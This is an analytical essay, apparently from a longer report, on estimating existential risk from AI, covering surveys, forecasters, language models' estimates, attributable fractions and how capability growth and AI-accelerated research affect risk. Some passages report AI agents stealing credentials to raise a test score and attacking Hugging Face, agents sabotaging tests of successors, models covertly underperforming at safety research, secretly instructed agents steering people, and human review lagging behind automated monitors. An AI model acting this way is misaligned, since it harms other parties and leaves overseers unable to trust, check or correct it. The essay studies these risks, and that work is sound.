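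AI Impacts avoids this kind of selection by writing to every researcher it can find who has published at six major venues. In the latest round, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or about 10%, Portfolio reports. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. About 760 of these respondents, equal to less than 4% of the addresses, put the risk at 10% or more. In principle, everyone who didn't reply could think the risk is zero.

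AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt this. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The best evidence is that researchers who said they had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result doesn't depend on people who were already worried.

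This doesn't rule out bias altogether. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had declined to take part for their reasons, and only 12 gave them. Two of the 12 objected to what the research might lead to, including support for slowing AI.

The median estimate among everyone invited to the survey could be as low as 1%, but that doesn't seem likely. About a quarter of those who responded in December 2024 put the risk at 1% or less. For at least half of those invited to hold that view, the people who hold it would have to be only about a third as likely to respond as everyone else. That is a much stronger response bias than any AI Impacts has measured. Women, for example, responded at about two thirds of the overall rate in 2023.

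The sample also probably includes too few people from frontier labs, which now publish less at the six venues. This could make the estimates too low if working with the newest models makes people more worried, or too high if worried people tend to avoid or leave the labs.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the 2023 survey together with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI. Readers might suspect that funders who share this focus want alarming results. AI Impacts replies that it has little incentive to please anyone because money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on payments to respondents, which are meant to reduce bias.

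### Medians and means

Suppose five people put the risk at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the 70% answer raises the mean to 17.2%. Answers to the 2023 survey are similarly skewed, so newspapers can accurately report either its median of 5% or its mean of 16%.

The mean makes sense if you think each respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives a 70% answer as much weight as any other. The median is better if you suspect that many of the extreme answers are careless. Either figure alone can hide disagreement. If nine people in ten said 0% and the tenth said 70%, the median would be 0% and the mean 7%.

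Medians can also exaggerate changes in opinion, because people like round numbers. The general question's median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but its mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across all three versions of the question, the share of researchers giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Because that share passed 50%, the median moved from one popular answer to the next.

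The choice between mean and median can determine whether the estimates show a trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

### Why superforecasters give lower numbers

The AI experts in FRI's tournament gave a median estimate about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. The gap remained strikingly large even though the tournament was meant to encourage people to learn from one another.

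In a study published in 2024, FRI investigated the gap by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. Both groups mostly kept their views. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The sceptics and the concerned group expected broadly similar things from AI over the next few years. They disagreed more about how quickly AI would transform the world after that, and about how much weight to give a theoretical argument about something that has never happened. The sceptics thought that big changes usually take a long time and wanted strong evidence before making an exception for AI. When FRI asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much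 closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

The sceptics have not predicted AI progress well, which matters if their low risk estimates depend partly on AI developing slowly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

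Other AI researchers have made similar mistakes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%. Less than three years later, OpenAI's agents were collecting other people's credentials to improve a test score. Researchers have also moved their forecast for when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one.

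Forecasters can underestimate AI progress without underestimating the risk by much. Suppose the superforecasters' 0.38% came from a 50% chance that dangerous AI would exist by 2100 and a 0.76% chance that it would then cause extinction. Even if they became certain that dangerous AI would arrive, their estimate would rise only to 0.76%. This correction could take them past 1% only if they had originally put the chance of its arrival below 38%. But faster progress might also leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the chance that dangerous AI causes extinction once it exists.

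I therefore think 0.38% is probably too low, but I can't say by how much. Good forecasters may be right that societies usually respond to danger, even if they are wrong about how soon it will arrive. Even 0.38% is not reassuring, since it is nearly four times the middle mark and 38 times Ord's estimate of the natural extinction risk per century.

### What agreement can establish

These groups disagree by a factor of more than 60, but the median estimate in each is at least one in a thousand. This is good evidence that concern about the risk extends beyond a few eccentrics. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about three quarters of respondents put the risk at 1% or more.

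Surveys of AI researchers are much weaker evidence about the risk itself than about what researchers believe. When most doctors agree that a drug works, they can usually point to trials, but no AI researcher has learned whether their estimate of extinction was accurate. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone an expert on how governments would respond to a dangerous one. And many respondents have heard the same few arguments, so if those arguments share a flaw, surveying more people won't reveal it. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates and studying the risk more closely, instead of acting on the exact numbers.

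Still, Ord and colleagues' correction for arguments that may be wrong applies to anyone who is sure the risk is tiny. If your own estimate is one in a million, but you give the superforecasters' 0.38% a 10% chance of being right, your overall estimate should be about 0.04%. If you give the researchers' 5% the same chance instead, it should be about 0.5%. To stay below 0.1%, you would have to give the researchers' estimate less than a 2% chance of being right.

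People can agree that the risk exceeds a given level and still disagree about what to do. Portfolio reports that in December 2024, 34% of respondents said faster progress would make them most optimistic, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% preferred the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, or they may have reached different kinds of researchers.

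In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their chief worry. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry mostly about misinformation.

### Asking the models

Estimates from AI systems vary the least. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question. Each model gave a probability, a range and the most likely cause, and Kauk repeated every query five times. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%.

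That is well above all three marks, and the models' answers vary far less than people's do. But the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included earlier surveys, and their developers then trained them to answer in particular ways, so the 241 models shouldn't be counted as 241 independent experts. In 18% of cases, the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, and warns that they could give the public a false impression that humans agree.

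Two results are harder to explain as a simple average. Models that cost more to use, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but a higher upper limit. More capable models may understand better what AI can do, or they may just be better at reproducing what worried experts have written. To find out, Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates and seeing whether their answers change.

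The models agreed even more closely about the cause. Loss of control accounted for 88% of their answers and competition between developers or countries for 10%, while almost none named malicious use. Human researchers are much more concerned about misuse. In the December 2024 survey, around 70% said that dangerous groups gaining access to tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. The models and the researchers answered different questions, since an engineered virus can be terrible without threatening humanity's future. Even so, the models' near-unanimity may reflect what people write about extinction more than the actual sources of danger.

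## What it means to be the main driver of a risk

Surveys of AI researchers mostly measure how likely they think a catastrophe is, not what they think would drive it. People can agree about every step that would lead to a catastrophe and still disagree about its main driver, because "main driver" has several meanings. It can mean something the catastrophe couldn't happen without, something that makes it more likely, or whoever deserves the blame.

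### Causes and background conditions

Suppose someone strikes a match in a barn and the barn burns down. On a counterfactual account of causation, the match was a cause of the fire because the barn wouldn't have burned without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) credits the best-known version to the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote in 1973 that we think of a cause as "something that makes a difference". But the barn wouldn't have burned without oxygen either, so oxygen was also a cause on this account.

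People tend to call whatever changed the main driver of an event. Hardly anyone would blame a barn fire on oxygen, which is always there, rather than on the match. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of a chamber to protect flammable material, investigators would blame a fire there on the leak that let the oxygen in. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a light switch. People treat it as the only cause of the light coming on because it is usually the last thing to change, and they remember the bulb only when it fails. AI capability is changing quickly, which may be part of the reason people single it out, but that doesn't show that it matters more than weak laws or vulnerable computer networks, which have been there all along.

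The philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) explained how such causes combine, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit couldn't have burned the house down by itself, but it was an indispensable part of a combination of conditions, such as flammable material nearby, that together were enough. That combination wasn't necessary, because the house could have caught fire in some other way.

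AI catastrophes would have a similar structure. High capability, unintended aims and weak oversight might together be enough for an AI takeover, though none would be enough alone. A nuclear war could start without any new AI capability if a government followed bad advice from an existing model. Advances in frontier capability can therefore be necessary for one route to catastrophe and play no part in another.

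Lewis also extended his account to cases involving chance. Suppose a bomb will explode if a Geiger counter clicks often enough within ten minutes, and someone turns a dial that lowers the number of clicks required. If the bomb explodes, turning the dial was a cause, because the explosion would otherwise have been much less likely. This version is closer to what people mean when they say capability advances drive existential risk, since few of them think greater capability makes a catastrophe certain.

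Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe an existential risk factor. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he measures a factor by how much lower the total risk would be without it. He thinks ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of existential risk over the next century, which is more than a percentage point, since he puts the total at one in six. His rough guess for climate change is between 0.1% and 1%.

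Ord points out that these amounts overlap and don't have to add up to the total. For example, poppinfresh (2022) argues in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* that tension between great powers could speed up the development of military AI. If so, either ending the tension or stopping AI advances might remove some of the same risk.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists express Ord's question as a fraction:

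attributable fraction = (risk with the factor − risk without it) / risk with it

In the driver claim, *s* stands for this quantity, with the growing capability of frontier labs' systems as the factor. Suppose the risk of an existential catastrophe is 10% when AI systems are very capable and safeguards are weak, and 1% otherwise. If both factors are present, removing either one would reduce the risk to 1%. Each factor therefore has an attributable fraction of (10 − 1) / 10, or 90%, and the two fractions add up to 180%.

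The arithmetic is correct because nine of the ten percentage points need both factors and so count towards both. Rothman and Greenland give a medical example with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. People who smoke and drink have 12 cases a year per 100,000, but would have 3 if they only drank and 4 if they only smoked. Smoking therefore accounts for 75% of the cases and alcohol for 67%.

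Forgetting this overlap can lead to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left for work. As Rothman and Greenland explain, these critics assumed that every case has only one cause. Someone who argues that capability can't account for most of the risk because misuse already accounts for 60% makes the same mistake.

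The overlap also means that an attributable fraction above one half isn't enough to make something *the* main driver. In the example, capability and weak safeguards both have fractions above one half.

Which factor looks more important can depend on what people compare. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of chicken that develops yellow legs if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible breed and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. OpenAI repeated its hacking tests on the same models, this time with its products' instructions and software, so the comparison could show the effect of safeguards but not of capability. Comparing weak and strong models under the same safeguards could make capability look like the whole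 explanation.

A factor's attributable fraction can also change when the factor itself doesn't. If there is only a 10% chance that safeguards will be weak, the total risk in the example is 1.9%. Without very capable systems it would still be 1%, so capability's attributable fraction falls from 90% to 47%. Better safeguards would then make it false that capability is the main driver, even if AI development didn't slow.

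How broadly people define a factor also affects how much of the risk it accounts for. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that being over 15 could have an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer, which would reveal nothing useful about its causes. Likewise, if the factor is AI having any capability, it accounts for 100% of the risk from AI by definition. The claim that capability advances are the main driver therefore needs a baseline, such as the capability of today's systems. Suppose the risk is 10% if capability keeps growing, 4% if it stays at today's level, and would have been 1% if it had stopped growing in 2022. Growth since 2022 then accounts for 90% of the risk, and growth from now on, which is all that a pause starting today can affect, accounts for 60%.

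### Dividing the risk with a Shapley value

If the fractions have to add up to 100%, dividing the overlap requires a rule. The best-known one is the Shapley value, from game theory. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they contribute on joining the group, taken over every possible order of joining. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts*, for example, applies this rule to customers who earn a discount together.

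In the AI example, the risk starts at 1% and the two factors together add nine percentage points:

| Order | Added by very capable systems | Added by weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems first | 0 points | 9 points |
| Weak safeguards first | 9 points | 0 points |
| Average | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |

Each factor gets 4.5 of the nine points. The remaining percentage point belongs to neither, because it would exist without them.

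The method divides the excess equally because it assumes that every order counts equally, that the whole excess must go to the listed factors, and that two factors that contribute equally to every possible group must get equal amounts. These rules are sensible for sharing a discount, but they don't establish what causes a catastrophe. If only one order counted, all nine points would go to whichever factor came last.

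The result also depends on how people list the factors. Suppose safeguards are weak only when the law and the labs' own monitoring both fail. If "weak safeguards" is split into those two factors, each of the three factors gets three points, and capability's share of the excess falls from a half to a third only because the list is longer. Rothman and Greenland think there is no reasonable way to divide the cause of the chickens' yellow legs between genes and diet, and the same seems true here. Although a Shapley value can settle how to split a bill, it's a poor way to decide whether the driver claim is true.

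### Responsibility

When a man buys a gun and kills someone with it, the sale and the shooting are both causes of the death. Most people put nearly all the blame on the shooter because he chose to kill. The manufacturer may deserve some blame too, for example if it had good reason to suspect what he was planning.

The manufacturer might reply that the buyer would have bought a similar gun from another company. If that is true, the victim would have died anyway, and the sale has an attributable fraction of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem in which two assassins are ready to shoot a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds back. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, but she still killed him. Lewis's account reaches the same verdict by tracing the chain of events from her decision to the death.

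A frontier lab can make the manufacturer's argument by pointing to the other labs. Suppose three labs could each build a dangerous system, and any one of them would do so if the others stopped. Each lab's attributable fraction is zero, since stopping alone changes nothing. But if the risk would fall from 10% to 1% if all three stopped, their combined fraction is 90%. So a lab may be right that its own withdrawal would make no difference, but the labs as a group could still be the main driver.

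Blame also depends on what people were supposed to do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone goes on holiday and their flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them, but only the gardener is to blame, because watering them was the gardener's job. Likewise, a lab that ignores a clear warning can deserve blame even if it adds very little to the total risk. A careful lab could add a lot of risk without deserving blame, by publishing a discovery whose danger nobody could have foreseen.

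A laboratory leak shows the difference between blaming someone and choosing what to fix. 80,000 Hours mentions that foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, leaked from a British laboratory in 2007. Suppose a similar case in which the virus escapes through a cracked drain and reaches a nearby herd. Removing the virus, the crack or the herd would have prevented the outbreak, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. Whoever was responsible for maintaining the drain is probably to blame. Repairing the drain would have prevented the outbreak for much less money than closing the laboratory, which would also have ended any vaccine research there.

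LeCun's view of the July attack on Hugging Face resembles this last point. The agents' hacking skill corresponds to the virus and the test environment to the drain, and he thinks OpenAI should have built a better test environment. That may have been the easiest way to prevent the attack. But unlike a virus, the agents searched for weaknesses, and more capable agents will probably find more of them, which makes it harder to treat containment as a separate problem from capabilities.

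### Capability advances, the labs' advances and the labs' conduct

People who blame "the labs" may mean any of three things. The first is capability advances in general, which include everything that makes AI systems able to do more, whoever is responsible. The second is frontier labs' own advances, which are only some of the total because other companies, universities and developers of open-weight models also contribute. The third is the labs' conduct, which is how they train, test, secure and release systems at a given level of capability. Bad conduct includes rewarding a model for cheating and failing to notice for a week that agents have broken into another company.

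The table shows the beliefs of an imaginary person who puts the current risk at 10%.

| Change | Risk that would remain | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes AI more capable | 1% | 90% |
| Frontier labs stop making it more capable, but other developers continue | 7% | 30% |
| Frontier labs continue, but with much better conduct | 4% | 60% |

This person should agree that capability advances account for most of the risk, but not that the frontier labs' advances do. The 30% reflects a belief that other developers would mostly catch up. If no other developer could, the figure would be close to 90%. Evidence that capability is dangerous is therefore not enough to show that the frontier labs' advances are the main driver.

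### Three readings of the driver claim

On the necessity reading, the driver claim means that the risk is non-negligible now but would be negligible without the frontier labs' advances. Finding one other route to existential catastrophe with a non-negligible probability, perhaps through existing models or slower developers, would refute it. Establishing it is much harder, because that requires showing that the combined probability of all the other routes is negligible.

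On the share reading, the labs' advances are the main driver if their attributable fraction, the share of the risk that would be absent without them, is more than half. Testing this requires estimates of the risk with and without those advances, for the same outcome and period. Attributable fractions can overlap, so more than one cause can exceed half. Calling the advances *the* main driver therefore also requires calculating the fractions for rival causes in the same way.

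A factor can pass either of these tests and fail the other. If the labs' advances raise the risk from 1% to 10%, they account for 90% of it, but the risk without them would still be ten times the middle mark of 0.1%. If they raise it from 0.09% to 0.12%, they account for a quarter of it, but the risk without them would be below that mark.

On the policy reading, calling the labs' advances the main driver means that acting on them would reduce the risk more than acting on anything else. A large attributable fraction isn't enough to show this. Levine argues that the fraction shows how much harm policymakers could prevent only if someone can name an intervention that would remove the factor's effect and change nothing else. She uses obesity as an example. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect their health very differently from widespread liposuction, even if both removed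 the same amount of weight. Similarly, a treaty, a licensing law and a collapse in investment could all slow the labs, but with very different effects on safety research and on the labs' competitors.

The policy reading therefore needs evidence about particular interventions, including how likely they are to work, what they cost and what else they would change. In the original example, capability and weak safeguards each account for 90% of a 10% risk. Suppose a pause has a 20% chance of holding and a programme to strengthen safeguards has a 50% chance of working. The pause would reduce the expected risk by 1.8 percentage points and the programme by 4.5. If the two cost about the same, weak safeguards would be the main driver on this reading. If better ways of checking compliance raised the pause's chance of holding to 80%, the pause would reduce the expected risk by 7.2 points, and capability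 would become the main driver.

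## How advances in capability change the risk

Advances in capability could raise the risk of an existential catastrophe by giving AI systems new dangerous abilities, leaving people less time to prepare for those abilities, and possibly speeding up AI research so that the next advances arrive sooner. But more capable systems can also lower the risk by helping people find security holes and study how to make AI safe.

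### Crossing thresholds

A steady improvement in capability can cause a sudden increase in danger, because many harmful plans fail unless every step works. If an attack has ten steps and an agent gets one try at each, a 50% chance of success per step means the whole attack works about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step, it works about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%.

The best-known measure of how much work AI systems can do without help is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and measures each task's length by how long it took the people. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. In METR's original results, the length of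 task that models could complete doubled every four months (equivalent to eightfold growth in a year), according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Some of the new abilities are plainly dangerous. This year Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, in every major operating system and web browser, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI). An attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, so this ability matters a great deal for cyberattacks. It is much weaker evidence of extinction risk, because extinction would also require some way of reaching the last survivors.

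Software can grade most of METR's original tasks, such as coding problems, but models may do worse at work that depends on judgement. For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

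Naam argues that time horizons, which measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, greatly exaggerate what it can do in real research. Inside Google and OpenAI, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine and 16 minutes respectively, even after he adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap exists because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark estimates three or four times as long as the companies' figures.

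This is a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about attacks. Someone who can try repeatedly without getting caught doesn't need 80% reliability. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Agents are also getting better at longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

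### Less time for safeguards

New abilities are less dangerous if safeguards are ready for them. Suppose the first warning comes when agents can carry out one-hour cyberattacks, and the serious danger starts at eight hours, which is three doublings later. If this time horizon doubles every eight months, people have two years to respond, but if it doubles every four months, they have one. A defence that takes 18 months to build would be ready six months early in the first case and six months late in the second, even though the danger starts at the same level of ability in both.

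In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He didn't say that labs had to stop immediately, and the passage gives no deadline or probability. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to such warnings by pointing out that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits. That is a good reason to doubt the company's commitment to restraint, but Pachocki could still be right about alignment, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that he is.

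Human review is a safeguard that already struggles to keep up with AI agents. According to Anthropic figures cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the company's agents a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review. Reviewers could work faster in an emergency, and many flags may be false alarms. But if the number of agents doubles, the same staff become responsible for twice as much activity.

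### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the best attempt to quantify the effect of faster progress, a survey of AI experts conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

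| Catastrophe by | Median with slow progress | Median with rapid progress | Share of the rapid-progress risk that goes with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 92% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 80% |

The last column applies the formula for the attributable fraction. For 2100, it is (10 − 2) / 10, or 80%.

But that 80% applies only if progress turns out to be rapid. If the chance of rapid progress is q, and slow progress is the only alternative, the total risk by 2100 is 2% plus 8% × q, and the second part is the amount that rapid progress adds. The share of the total that goes with rapid progress is therefore:

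share = 8q / (2 + 8q)

This comes to 29% if q is 10%, 50% if q is 25%, and two thirds if q is 50%. Someone who accepts the panel's medians should therefore attribute most of the risk to rapid progress only if they think the chance of rapid progress is above 25%. The survey's published results don't include an estimate of that chance. The 23% from the institute's earlier survey is the share of panellists expected to call progress rapid, not the probability that progress will be rapid. If it were used as that probability, rapid progress would account for just under half of the risk.

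The 80% is also uncertain. It compares two medians, and an expert who gave 2% for slow progress might have given 3% or 30% for rapid progress. The scenarios probably differ in more than speed. A world with rapid progress might also have more investment and fiercer competition between countries, and some of the extra risk could come from those differences. But even with slow progress, AI could improve a great deal between 2030 and 2100. Part of the 2% may therefore come from advances in capability, which would make 80% too low.

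A global catastrophe also isn't necessarily existential. If 1 in 10 of these disasters were permanent, the existential risk by 2100 would be 0.2% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. If 1 in 100 were, the risks would be 0.02% and 0.1%. Neither calculation includes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive.

The panel's other answers somewhat support the idea of thresholds. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, an increase of about half. In the panel's forecasts, the same change in progress makes a global catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. This is roughly what we would expect if ordinary fraud is already easy but a catastrophe requires many difficult steps to succeed.

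The median expert also attributes a larger share of all global catastrophic risk to AI when progress is faster, about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while those who gave it a low share thought that other dangers were substantial without it. The two groups disagree partly about how to count overlapping causes.

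Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk by leaving policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Such smaller disasters seem likely, since the median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage.

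### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If AI systems do more of the research that produces better AI, each advance could bring the next one sooner. In a September 2026 paper, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others ask what would happen if this set off an intelligence explosion. They define it as an acceleration of AI progress "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less" (quoted in Pistillo et al.).

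Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each round of improvements produces AI that doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. If each round needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and any number of rounds would fit within four years. If each round needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down even though the speed of research doubles every round.

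The work that people still do also limits how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the other 10%, research could go at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. A company that has automated most of its research therefore gains a lot by automating the rest, and keeping people involved puts it at a disadvantage against competitors. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

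The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main conclusion, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason for the speedup.

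METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports. If progress now runs at twice its old speed, this implies that it would run at about 1.2 times that speed without AI's help. But estimates of the acceleration itself vary widely:

| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
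| Anthropic's index of test scores for its own models | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's results with different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's result with other labs' models included | 1.4 times |
| The philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the test scores | 1.4 times |

Ord's estimate is lower because Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence. He may be right, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argues that publishing the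 details would show other companies how to go faster.

Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam summarises, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's results also suggest a smaller effect. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher.

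Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than any of these measurements show. Those who use its most capable internal model say they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress is nowhere near 12 times as fast, so either staff overestimate the benefit or other steps in the research slow it down. Both explanations are plausible. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it warned that people often answer such surveys inaccurately.

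Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years' progress in one. In August it reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two, although METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. But on 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. It hasn't published enough of its forecasts for anyone else to judge them.

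AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, perhaps enough to double the pace of progress there, but the evidence doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. METR found that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, and OpenAI's researchers told the company that the key ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration within a year, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

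Automated research could increase the risk even without an intelligence explosion. Pistillo and colleagues describe a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor or sabotages the tests that would expose it, so the successor is more capable and also misaligned. They report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to be misaligned. The danger seems small for now. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

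### Capability as a source of safety

A model that can find a security hole for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner to fix. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that earlier bug-finding software helped defenders more than attackers, which suggests that Mythos's discoveries could make computers safer overall. That depends on how quickly the computers' owners install the fixes. A hospital with old equipment and few technical staff may remain vulnerable for years.

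Better AI also improves monitoring. OpenAI took days to notice the July attack on Hugging Face. In an incident it disclosed in September, its automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Pistillo and colleagues. It then took people another two and a half hours to stop the run.

AI could also do some of the research needed to make its successors safe. If it sped up safety research as much as capability research, faster progress would be less worrying. The evidence so far suggests that it might speed up safety research less, because much of that research depends on judgement. METR's staff found none of the models' ideas useful for designing tests for AI systems, which is safety work. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 29% of those that involve building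 environments to train and test models. The pattern isn't entirely clear, though, since the agents also do badly at some engineering work that has little to do with safety.

People can also put more of their own effort into safety. OpenAI reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth sped up after the Hugging Face attack. The growth came from new hires and from researchers who changed what they worked on, so it shows that people respond to warnings, not that capable AI automatically produces more safety research.

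Even if AI becomes good at safety research, people have to be able to trust its results. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report on models covertly underperforming at safety research tasks. They also describe a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose it 86% of the time. A misaligned system might therefore help with capability research, where its developers can measure the results, while secretly underperforming at alignment research.

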